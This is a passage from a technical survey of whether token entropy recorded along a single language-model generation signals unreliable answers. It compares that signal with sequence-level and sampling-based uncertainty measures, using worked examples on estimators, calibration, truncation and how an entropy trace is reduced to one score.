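# Entropy along a generation path as a reliability signal for language models, compared with sequence-level uncertainty measures

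## Predicted distributions, entropy and unreliable outputs

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and software builds an answer by choosing pieces according to those probabilities. Some answers are wrong, but they usually read as fluently as right ones. Because the model already computes the probabilities, researchers have long tried to use them to detect unreliable outputs. An output may deserve less trust where the model spreads its probability over many continuations, and entropy is the standard measure of that spread. One can track entropy throughout a single generation to judge how reliable the result is. The main alternatives use only the probability of the finished output or compare several outputs for the same prompt.

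### From a distribution to a text

Most language models work from left to right through a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For the next position, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A decoding rule picks a token, the software appends it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. Each choice becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so an early false claim can lead to later ones, as Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*.

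The simplest decoding rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is. The software divides every logit by T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) uses the example of a model filling the gap in "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates". The model gives *raise* a probability of 0.6, *cut* 0.3 and *hold* 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, these probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at a temperature of 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

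A diffusion language model instead starts from an answer made entirely of placeholders, called masks, and at each step computes a distribution for every masked position at once. The decoding rule fills some of those positions, often the ones with the most sharply peaked distributions, and leaves the rest for later steps, so the last word of an answer may be filled in before the first. In both kinds of model, the generation path is the ordered series of states that the model passes through while producing one output.

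### Token entropy and surprisal

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token it actually produced, −log p. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Token entropy is the Shannon entropy of the whole predicted distribution at one step:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is the average surprisal of all the tokens the model might produce, weighted by their probabilities. For the Bank of Canada sentence, the sum has three terms.

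| Token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) | Probability × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| raise | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| cut | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| hold | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| Token entropy | | | 0.90 |

If the decoding rule picks *raise*, the surprisal is 0.51 nats, and if it picks *hold*, the surprisal is 2.30. The entropy is 0.90 either way, because it depends on the distribution and not on which token is picked. If *raise* keeps its probability of 0.6 but the remaining 0.4 is spread over four hundred other tokens with 0.001 each, the surprisal of *raise* is still 0.51 nats, but the entropy rises to about 3.07.

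Temperature also changes the entropy. The three-token distribution has an entropy of 0.59 nats at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.04 nats at a temperature of 2, so two entropies are comparable only if they were measured at the same temperature. The token entropies of one generation path, listed in order, form its entropy trace. Their sum or average is the path entropy.

None of these quantities measures truth. If the three candidate tokens had been *raise*, *increase* and *lift*, with the same probabilities, the entropy would still be 0.90 nats, but a reader would have no reason to worry. Vashurin and colleagues point out more generally that a model's raw distributions mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about phrasing and about which correct thing to mention. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 uncertainty measures on five models, using matched versions of the same question,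 and reports that performance drops consistently when a question is ambiguous or has several valid answers.

### Three uses of a score

A score here is any number computed from a generation to judge it. This section focuses on label-free scores, which can be computed without correct answers, human ratings or a trained verifier. Some people want such a score to tell them whether a prompt is hard for the model, so that they can use more computation on it or pass it to a stronger model. Others want to know whether a single answer is wrong, or which of several candidate answers to the same prompt is best.

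These are quite different problems, as the usual measure of ranking shows. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as less reliable than a random right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every entropy would not change the AUROC.

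In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) imagine an easy question and a hard one, with ten answers each. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten get a certainty score of one. Only one answer to the hard question is right, and all ten get zero. Pooling the twenty answers gives 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 81 pairs, the scores tie in 18, and the wrong answer has the higher score in one, so the AUROC is 0.9. This is high because the score separates the easy question from the hard one. Within either question, every answer has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the score can't help choose among the answers.

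Zhou and colleagues found something close to this in real models when they tested five reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. They scored each response by its average negative token entropy, computed from the 20 most probable tokens at each step. When a model had different success rates on two questions, the easier question had the higher average score 66.4% of the time. When a model gave a right and a wrong response to the same question, the right one had the higher score 53.2% of the time, barely better than chance. The second figure varied a lot between models, from 48.2% for Gemma 4-26B to 66.6% for the smaller Gemma 4-E4B.

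Part of this gap comes from the choice of questions. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong help a score that sorts questions, but they offer no pair of right and wrong responses to compare. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the questions with both kinds of response, the advantage shrank. It remained for entropy but was no longer clearly different from zero for another of their measures, the distance between the logits of the first and the twentieth token.

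A score can get a high AUROC for detecting wrong answers just by tracking question difficulty, because most tests pool answers to many different questions. For the logit-distance measure, Zhou and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.799 but only 0.583 for right–wrong pairs from the same question. On average, 99% of the right–wrong pairs in the pool came from different questions, so the weak same-question result had little effect on the pooled AUROC.

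A score can also rank answers to the same prompt correctly but fail when answers to different prompts are compared. For example, the summed path entropy might be 10 nats for the right answer and 12 for the wrong one on a prompt that needs a short reply, and 100 and 120 on a prompt that needs a long one. Picking the answer with the lower total is correct for both prompts. But when the four answers are pooled, the AUROC falls to 0.75, because the right long answer has a higher total than the wrong short one.

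### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

When a language model is sampled repeatedly on the same question, it may give several different wrong answers or the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and fifteen answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 all mean the same as the greedy answer. They call all other errors inconsistent.

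Uncertainty scores detect inconsistent errors much better than self-consistent ones. Tan and colleagues measured semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers, across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of short factual questions. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent ones. Some of this drop follows from the definition, since the samples agree on every self-consistent error but sometimes vary a little when the answer is right. But a score based on the answer's token probabilities, which doesn't directly use agreement between samples, also dropped, from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63.

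The Bank of Canada sentence shows why. If a model gives *raise* a probability of 0.99 but the bank is about to hold, the entropy is close to zero and the answer is wrong. This is a confident error, meaning a wrong answer with low measured uncertainty. Pesaranghader and Li say that token entropy and semantic entropy fail completely on such cases, which seems right if the score uses only the model's own distribution.

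Repeated errors may well make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent (repeated) errors in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors fell markedly with model size, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. All nine models are from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 generations, so it is unclear how far the trend extends to current models.

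### Calibration and abstention

An entropy score, such as 0.9 nats, has to be converted into a probability before a user can tell how likely the answer is to be right. This normally means fitting a curve to past answers whose correctness is known, so the conversion needs labels even though computing the score may not. Vashurin and colleagues recommend a fit that never reverses the order of two scores.

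Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so 70% of the answers given a probability of 0.7 should be right. The common summary measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by stated probability and averages the gap between probability and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. Calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and is perfectly calibrated because it assigns every answer a confidence of 0.6.

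The Brier score partly reflects this difference. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The constant 0.6 has a Brier score of 0.24. Suppose a better confidence score, applied to 100 answers from the same model, gives 0.9 to fifty of them, of which 45 are right, and 0.3 to the other fifty, of which 15 are right. Calibration is again perfect, but the Brier score falls to 0.15 and the AUROC rises from 0.5 to about 0.81. The improvement of 0.09 in the Brier score is called resolution, the part that depends on how well the stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

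Real signals can differ in resolution while looking alike on calibration. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.036 and agreement between samples had 0.043, a difference within the noise. The resolution of the agreement signal was more than twice as high. (The calibration figures come from different sets of questions for each signal, so the comparison is rough.)

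A well-calibrated score can still be unsuitable for choosing among candidates. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer et al., 2025) compared several kinds of confidence score on nine models. Asking the model for a plain 0 or 1 gave the lowest calibration error, 0.005 after rescaling. But when a right and a wrong answer to the same question were compared, this score favoured the right one in only 52.2% of cases. The probability that the model assigns to "1" when it judges its own answer had a higher calibration error, 0.030, but favoured the right answer in 62.3% of cases.

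With abstention, the system answers only where the score is good enough, and otherwise declines or hands the question to a person. In the example with 100 answers, withholding every answer with a score of 0.3 leaves 50 answers with five errors, so the error rate drops from 40% to 10%. But this also withholds 15 of the 60 right answers.

Even when a confidence measure has a respectable AUROC, using it to filter out errors can discard many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, and found that reducing errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only from 0.95 upwards. By their reading of the literature, published values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. The exact percentages lost depend on the shape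 of the simulated confidence distribution.

### From translation scores to single-generation signals

Confidence scores of this sort are older than large language models and were first used in speech recognition. *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (Ueffing and Ney, 2007) reports that work on statistical machine translation followed in 2003, including a summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University. Ueffing and Ney scored each translated word by adding up the probabilities of all the candidate translations that contained it, and marked words that scored below a threshold as probable errors.

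Neural translation systems made a simpler approach possible. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) used the average token entropy over a translated sentence as a quality score, which required no training and no reference translation. They also tried the average log-probability of the chosen tokens, which can be high for a bad translation when the system is overconfident. Average token entropy has been a standard baseline since.

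Researchers then began comparing several outputs. Vashurin and colleagues trace this approach from a 2021 proposal by Malinin and Gales, who estimated entropy over whole sequences by sampling, to the semantic entropy of Kuhn and colleagues in 2023. The *raise*/*increase* problem motivated this work. Token statistics take little compute, but a model may divide its probability between phrasings that mean the same thing. Sampling addresses this problem but requires generating every answer many times.

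In 2025 and 2026, researchers returned to single-generation signals because repeated sampling takes so much compute. Zhou and colleagues describe how several groups began to use the token distributions of reasoning models' long outputs to pick answers, stop weak attempts early or provide a training reward. For short factual answers, *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) used only the entropy of the first meaningful token. This measure had an average AUROC of 0.820, against 0.793 for agreement in meaning over ten samples, and needed about one eleventh of the compute for generation. The difference was statistically significant in only three of six comparisons, on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Gabriel and Wang describe the result as matching the sampling method.

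Two methods that compare sampled outputs did best overall when *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming, although the ranking of methods depended on the task. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) treats sampling-based methods and token probabilities as complementary. When all the samples mean the same thing, there is no variation in meaning for semantic entropy to measure, so the paper's system uses the token probabilities instead.

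## Recording entropy along a path, and what the total estimates

The sum of the token entropies along one generation estimates how uncertain the model is about the prompt as a whole, which follows from the chain rule of entropy. The rule doesn't show that an output with a low sum is better than another output for the same prompt.

### The chain rule and two estimators

In a left-to-right model, the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the token that ends the text. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the output's surprisal, called its sequence surprisal, is the sum of its token surprisals. Sequence entropy is the average sequence surprisal of all the outputs the model might produce for a prompt, weighted by their probabilities. It depends only on the model and the prompt, so it is the same whichever output the model produces.

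For a text of two tokens, the chain rule is

H(Y₁, Y₂) = H(Y₁) + Σ p(y₁) H(Y₂ | y₁)

where H(Y₂ | y₁) is the entropy of the second distribution if the first token was y₁. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the first step plus the average entropy of the second step, weighted by how likely each first token is. Longer texts work the same way. Sequence entropy therefore equals the summed path entropy, averaged over all the paths that sampling could take.

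Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real model, because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with their length. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, studied translation and speech recognition and gave two ways to estimate it from n sampled outputs. Without the division by length that they also apply, the two estimates are

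surprisal estimate = (1/n) × the sum of the n sequence surprisals

entropy estimate = (1/n) × the sum of the n summed path entropies

Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that their average over repeated sampling equals the sequence entropy. For the surprisal estimate, this follows from the definition of sequence entropy. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, prove it for the entropy estimate, for outputs of any length, as long as the sequence entropy is finite. Their proof uses the fact that, after any unfinished text, the token entropy is by definition the average surprisal of the next token over all the tokens the model might pick. Replacing the surprisal with the entropy therefore leaves the average unchanged at each step, and so also for the whole sum.

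Malinin and Gales expect the entropy estimate to be more stable with few samples, because it uses the whole distribution at each step. The surprisal estimate uses only the probabilities of the tokens that were drawn, which makes it noisier but more sensitive to the particular outputs in the sample. In the Bank of Canada example, the surprisal depends on which word is drawn, but the entropy does not. If the text ended after that one word, a single sample would give the exact sequence entropy. In a longer text, the entropy estimate still varies between samples, because the early tokens determine which distributions come later.

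### Ten equally likely outputs

Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. If it is A, the model generates one of nine equally likely tokens and then stops. If it is B, the model stops immediately. Each of the ten possible outputs has a probability of 0.1.

The first step has an entropy of 0.325 nats. The second step, which occurs only after A, has an entropy of log 9, or 2.197 nats.

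| | Each of the nine outputs through A | The output B | Average over samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence surprisal (nats) | 2.303 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| Summed path entropy (nats) | 2.522 | 0.325 | 2.303 |
| Surprisal per token | 1.151 | 2.303 | 1.266 |
| Path entropy per token | 1.261 | 0.325 | 1.168 |

The first two rows have the same average, as the chain rule requires. The ten outputs are equally likely, but their summed path entropies differ by a factor of almost eight, so anyone who picked the output with the lowest path entropy would always pick B.

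The summed path entropy is also less stable than the surprisal here. Every sample has a surprisal of 2.303 nats, which is exactly the sequence entropy. The summed path entropy is 0.22 nats too high in nine samples out of ten and 1.98 nats too low in the tenth, so its standard deviation is 0.66 nats.

The averages hold only for outputs sampled at random from the model's own distribution. Greedy decoding would always go through A and give 2.522 nats. Huang and colleagues also use outputs from beam search, which looks for highly probable outputs, but they note that their proof assumes random sampling.

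### Does the entropy estimate vary less?

Rao–Blackwellization replaces a sampled quantity with its exact average given some information. By a standard theorem, this never increases the variance. For a single token, the entropy is the exact average of the surprisal given the text so far, so it varies no more than the surprisal does. This guarantee doesn't extend to the sum over a whole path, as the ten-output example shows, although two recent papers apply it there.

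*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) presents a way to estimate how far one model's distribution over texts is from another's. The usual estimate adds up the log-ratios of the two models' probabilities for the sampled tokens. The new estimate replaces each log-ratio with its exact average at that step, just as path entropy replaces each sampled token's surprisal with its average. The paper states as a theorem that the new estimate never has a higher variance than the usual one.

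The proof treats the terms for different steps as if they came from independent paths, and later as terms from a single path, which changes the variance. The variances of the steps add up for independent paths, but steps on a single path can be correlated. In the ten-output example, the variations in surprisal at the two steps cancel exactly. Token A has a low surprisal (0.105) and is followed by a high one (2.197), while B has a high surprisal (2.303) and adds none after it. Path entropy replaces both first terms with 0.325, so the variations no longer cancel.

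*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) makes the same claim for entropy itself. It uses the sum of token entropies over the next few steps to adjust the choice of the next token, and argues that this sum is the average surprisal given all the distributions along the path. But those distributions can reveal which tokens were drawn. In the example, the second distribution shows whether the first token was A or B. Given that information, the average surprisal is still 2.303 nats for every output, which isn't the path entropy.

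Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, correct the claim. Two of the four authors, Vieira and Cotterell, also wrote the 2025 paper, and the new one says that the earlier variance guarantee "does not hold in general". It gives an exact condition instead. If S is the sequence surprisal, P the summed path entropy and D = S − P the difference between them, P varies no more than S exactly when

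Cov(S, D) ≥ ½ Var(D)

In the ten-output example, S is constant, so the left side is zero, while the right side is 0.217. The condition can also be written as Cov(P, D) ≥ −½ Var(D). D is large when the sampled tokens were more surprising than expected under their distributions. So path entropy is the steadier estimate unless unexpectedly surprising tokens tend to be followed by much lower entropy, for instance because they end the text.

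A perfect estimate would also take into account how each token changes the entropy still to come. After A, another 2.197 nats are on the way, and after B there are none. Re and colleagues show that adding the expected remaining entropy in this way would remove the variance altogether, but computing it is usually as hard as the original problem. A practical alternative is to mix the two estimates:

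S − α(S − P)

Setting α to 0 gives the surprisal, and setting it to 1 gives the path entropy. The best value of α never does worse than surprisal alone. In the example the best value is 0.

Path entropy does seem to be steadier in practice. Amini and colleagues compared a GPT-2 model before and after fine-tuning on film reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 samples for each. With one sample per estimate, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the usual method and 0.11 for theirs, so the variance was roughly halved. Re and colleagues tested seven quantities, including entropy, and found a lower variance in every configuration. In the best case, matching their method would take 17 times as many ordinary samples. The lower variance therefore looks like a reliable tendency of real models, though it is not mathematically guaranteed.

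### What this implies for choosing among candidates

The chain rule justifies using path entropy to estimate how uncertain the model is about a prompt. A single path may give a poor estimate, but averaging over several paths improves it.

Path entropy, treated as an estimate of sequence entropy, gives no basis for choosing among candidates for the same prompt. The candidates all share one sequence entropy, so any difference between their path entropies is sampling error. The low value for B in the example is an underestimate, not evidence that B is better.

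Path entropy could still be useful for choosing between responses to the same question. For example, correct reasoning might lead a model through more sharply peaked distributions than incorrect reasoning does. But this is an empirical claim about particular models and tasks, and it needs separate evidence. The results of Zhou and colleagues in the previous section are consistent with this, since average token entropy separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right and wrong responses to the same question.

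Sequence surprisal does describe the individual output, since it gives the output's exact probability under the model. Here too, experiments are needed to determine whether more probable outputs are more often correct.

### Sum or mean

Longer outputs have more steps, so their summed entropy is usually higher. Malinin and Gales divide by the number of tokens to compare outputs of different lengths. This division changes both what the estimators measure and how they rank outputs.

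The lower half of the table above shows the effect. Before the division, all ten outputs have the same surprisal. After it, the outputs through A have half the surprisal of B because they have twice as many tokens. Path entropy per token is still lower for B, so the two scores rank the outputs in opposite orders.

The averages in the table no longer agree either. Malinin and Gales say that both of their estimators become exact with enough samples. This is true of the totals, but their formulas divide each output's total by its own length, so the averages converge to different values, 1.266 and 1.168 nats per token. The limits agree if all outputs have the same length, or if the average total is divided by the average length. In the example, this second method gives 2.303 / 1.9, or 1.212 nats per token, with either estimator. It weights every token equally, whereas dividing each output separately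 weights every output equally, so tokens in short outputs count more.

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, call the undivided total canopy entropy. They define it as the expected sum of token entropies along a path, averaged over prompts, and prove that it equals the joint entropy of an output's length and content. A finished text determines its length, so this joint entropy is the average sequence entropy. It is the sum of uncertainty about the length and uncertainty about the content once the length is known, which are 0.325 and 1.978 nats in the ten-output example. Raising e to the power of the total gives an effective number of outputs, which is exactly ten in this example.

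The sum and the mean can move in opposite directions in real models. Cheng and colleagues compared three models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They sampled 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts on four tasks. When Gemma-3-12B wrote stories, tuning reduced the effective number of choices per token from 7.98 to 2.22, but the total entropy rose from 692 to 892 nats because the tuned model wrote much longer stories. These figures imply an average of about 330 tokens before tuning and 1,120 after it. Tuning therefore appears to make the model much less uncertain when measured by the mean, but more uncertain when measured by the sum.

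Dividing a score by length doesn't make it independent of length, either. For Qwen3-8B on programming tasks, the correlation between output length and entropy per token was −0.41 before instruction tuning and 0.61 after it. The correlation rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. A per-token mean can therefore favour long outputs in one model and short outputs in another.

Only the sum estimates sequence entropy, but the mean, which describes a typical step, may be more useful when outputs vary widely in length for reasons unrelated to reliability. Anyone reporting a path entropy should say whether it is a sum or a mean and, for a mean, how they divided by length.

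### Getting the distributions

If a model's weights are available, the software can save the logits at each step of a generation, or recover them by feeding the finished output back through the model. The extra computation is small because the model already computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Amini and colleagues point out that their method, which like path entropy needs a sum over the vocabulary at each step, has the same overall complexity as ordinary sampling. Storing the logits can be a bigger problem, so it makes sense to compute the entropy immediately and keep only that and the probability of the chosen token.

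The trace should include the last step, where the model ends the text, because the chain rule counts that step like any other. Limiting output length causes a related error. Cheng and colleagues, who stopped their outputs at 4,000 tokens, show that such a limit can only lower the estimated total. The reduction is at most the average number of tokens cut off times the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so it is small if few outputs reach the limit.

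Computing path entropy requires the next-token distribution at each step, which commercial services don't always provide. *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (Gruber and Buettner, 2024) notes that this distribution is often unavailable for closed models and proposes an uncertainty measure that needs only the sampled texts. If a service returns only text, one can't compute path entropy. If it returns just the probability of each chosen token, one can compute sequence surprisal but not path entropy. If it returns the k most probable tokens at each step with their probabilities, one can approximate the entropy. Services can change what they return from one model to the next, so the documentation for the exact model is worth checking.

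### Before or after temperature

Software can record the distribution before or after it divides the logits by the temperature. The chain rule applies to the distribution that produced the samples, so estimating the sequence entropy of a system that samples at a temperature of 0.5 requires entropies recorded after the division. If a decoding rule excludes improbable tokens, the entropies must also be recorded after that exclusion. Cheng and colleagues, for example, sampled only from the 100 most probable tokens and computed the entropy over the same 100, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one.

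If the software samples at one temperature but records entropies computed at another, the average total doesn't estimate the sequence entropy at either temperature. In the ten-output example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.988 and reduces the sequence entropy from 2.303 to 2.236 nats. Sampling at 0.5 but recording the original entropies gives an average total of 2.496 nats, which is higher than both.

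Recording entropy before the division by temperature can still be sensible for a score that only has to rank outputs. The entropies then all refer to the same underlying model, and changing the temperature doesn't directly rescale them, so the threshold for a "high" entropy is less likely to need adjusting.

If it is unclear which probabilities a service returns, one can send the same prompt at two temperatures and compare the values for the first token. If they match apart from small numerical differences, the service reports probabilities computed before the logits are divided by the temperature.

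### Using only the most probable tokens

If only the k most probable tokens are available, the simplest approximation adds up −p log p for those tokens and ignores the rest. The result is always too low, since every missing term is positive or zero. The size of the error depends on ε, the total probability of the missing tokens. It is largest when that probability is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, which gives the bound

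error ≤ ε log((V − k) / ε)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) use this bound for the Entropy Area Score in *Uncertainty Under the Curve*. To compute the score, they insert the start of a final answer after each reasoning step, measure the entropy, and sum the results. With k = 20 and a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens, the top tokens covered 99.87% of the probability on average. The average bound was 0.031 bits (0.021 nats), less than 5% of the average entropy of 0.66 bits.

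Some errors are much larger than the average. At the 99th percentile, the top 20 tokens covered 97.54% of the probability and the bound was 0.56 bits, nearly as large as the average entropy. These figures also may not hold for free text, because the inserted text prompts the model for a short answer and there may be fewer plausible next tokens than in ordinary prose.

The example from the previous section, with one token at 0.6 and four hundred at 0.001, shows how badly truncation can underestimate entropy. The true entropy is 3.07 nats. The top 20 tokens cover only 61.9% of the probability, and their terms add up to 0.44 nats. Rescaling their probabilities to sum to one lowers the estimate further, to 0.23 nats. With a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens, the omitted terms could add up to 4.91 nats, so the top 20 probabilities only show that the entropy is between 0.44 and 5.35 nats.

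Truncation therefore distorts entropy most where the model has many plausible continuations. Entropy should be highest at these steps, so a truncated trace can miss the peaks that a score is meant to detect. Recording ε at each step adds almost no overhead and shows where this might have happened. Another option is to repeat part of the analysis with a larger k. Cheng and colleagues did this with 5,000 tokens instead of 100, and their main findings held.

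### Surprising text raises the entropy of what follows

A model's entropy also depends on how surprising it finds the text it has already read. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested this by giving Llama-3.1-70B a fixed text and adding a single token, which they varied from the most probable continuation to much less probable ones. They then measured the entropy of the next distribution. If S is the surprisal of the added token, H the entropy before it and ΔH the change in entropy after it, the results roughly followed a straight line:

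ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

Entropy tended to rise after a token that was more surprising than expected and fall after one that was less surprising than expected. The slope a was similar for web text and chats. The constant β was close to zero for web text but strongly negative at the start of a chat response, where entropy fell even if the token was exactly as surprising as expected.

The effect seems to be causal. Asvin G. and Lindsey found patterns in the model's activations that tracked the surprisal of the latest token. Pushing the activations towards the high-surprisal patterns raised the output entropy, and pushing them the other way lowered it.

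This also explains why entropy drifts during generation at some temperatures. At a temperature of 1, the average surprisal of a sampled token equals the entropy, so there is no drift on average. At lower temperatures, sampling picks probable tokens more often. For the Bank of Canada sentence, the average surprisal of the chosen token, measured on the original distribution, is 0.69 nats at a temperature of 0.5, 0.90 at 1 and 1.09 at 2. When Asvin G. and Lindsey had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B (the version without chat training) continue web texts, its entropy stayed roughly flat as the text went on at a temperature of 1, fell at lower temperatures and rose at a high one.

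Temperature affects an entropy trace by rescaling each distribution and by changing which tokens are sampled, which in turn changes later distributions. Recording entropy before dividing the logits by the temperature removes only the rescaling. Two traces sampled at different temperatures may therefore still differ for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers, and a falling trace at a low temperature doesn't necessarily mean that the model is getting closer to a correct answer.

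Entropy also depends on whether the model wrote the text itself. Chat-trained models had three to four times lower entropy on their own responses than on other text. In a comparison of five models answering the same 20 prompts, every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The gap was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token at about 70 billion. Base models had no such gap. All of these models are well behind the current frontier, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

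A model's token entropies are therefore a poor way to compare its answers with another model's, because its own answers would start with an advantage whether or not they were correct. Text that a user or program inserts into a response can cause a similar problem. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked a chat model to pick a topic, but supplied the opening words of its response, on a topic they had chosen. For all eight kinds of topic they tried, entropy over the following tokens was higher than when the prompt had asked for that topic.

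The link between surprisal and later entropy may also explain why path entropy usually varies less than sequence surprisal. The ten-output example depends on a surprising token that leads to lower entropy, but in real models surprising tokens seem to lead to higher entropy most of the time. A surprising token then adds to sequence surprisal twice, through its own surprisal and through the more uncertain steps after it, while path entropy includes only the later effect. The exceptions are probably prompts where an improbable early token leads to a very short answer.

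## Turning the entropy trace into one score

An answer of 200 tokens has a trace of 200 entropies, but ranking answers requires one number per answer. The sum and the mean weight every token equally. Other methods use only the most uncertain stretch of the trace, its end, or its shape. Different methods can rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

### One spike among 200 tokens

Suppose answers A and B each have 200 tokens. In A, the 150th token has an entropy of 2.0 nats and every other token has an entropy of 0.05. In B, every token has an entropy of 0.08.

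| Method | Answer A | Answer B | Looks less reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11.95 | 16.00 | B |
| Mean | 0.060 | 0.080 | B |
| Maximum | 2.00 | 0.08 | A |
| Worst window (highest mean of 4 tokens in a row) | 0.54 | 0.08 | A |
| Mean of the last 10 tokens | 0.05 | 0.08 | B |
| Variance | 0.019 | 0 | A |
| Slope (nats per token) | 0.00014 | 0 | A |

A looks more reliable by its mean entropy because the spike, spread over 200 tokens, adds only 0.01 nats, an effect known as dilution. An entropy of 2.0 nats is about the same as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. If the 150th token is a digit in a calculation, A is probably the riskier answer. If it is a choice between "so" and "therefore", the spike is harmless and the mean may be the better guide.

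The maximum avoids dilution, but it tends to rise with length because longer answers have more chances to contain a spike. If each token has a 1% chance of a large spike, an answer of 20 tokens has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and an answer of 500 tokens has a 99% chance. Scoring the worst window is less sensitive to a single odd token but requires choosing a width. Scoring only the last tokens makes sense if the final answer comes at the end, but it misses an error made halfway through.

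Variance and slope describe the shape of the trace and ignore its level. A model that is equally undecided at every token has a variance of zero, however high its entropy is. The slope depends on where a spike falls. If A's spike were at the 50th token, its slope would be −0.00015 and A would look more reliable than B. (Scores built from the least confident group of tokens, or from the tail of a response, come up later as ways to choose among candidates.)

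### Which tokens carry the entropy

Real reasoning traces look more like A than like B. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B generated while answering problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. It found that 50.64% of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% were above 0.672 nats. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li et al., 2026) found the same pattern in 45.9 million tokens from three models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy added almost nothing to the total entropy.

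Wang and colleagues also averaged the entropy for each frequent token. The averages were highest for words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", and words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose". They were lowest for word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) examined passages where most tokens were in the top 5% of their trace by entropy, and also found mostly transition words and few subject terms.

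Guan and colleagues conclude that average entropy works as a soft count of transition words. To detect when a model has started reasoning in circles, they divide the mean entropy of a recent window by the mean of the whole trace so far. The ratio stays near 1 during steady reasoning and rises when transition words suddenly become more frequent. Because the baseline comes from the same trace, the method doesn't need an absolute entropy threshold, which would have to be adjusted for each model and task.

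The soft count is approximate. Guan and colleagues identify the high-entropy tokens with a word cloud that includes only complete English words, so digits and symbols could not appear in it.

### Why connecting words dominate

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, explain the high entropy of connecting words by splitting each prediction into three choices. The model can write a connective or go straight to the content, it can choose between connectives, and it can choose between pieces of content. If s is the total probability of all connectives, including formatting tokens, the token entropy is exactly

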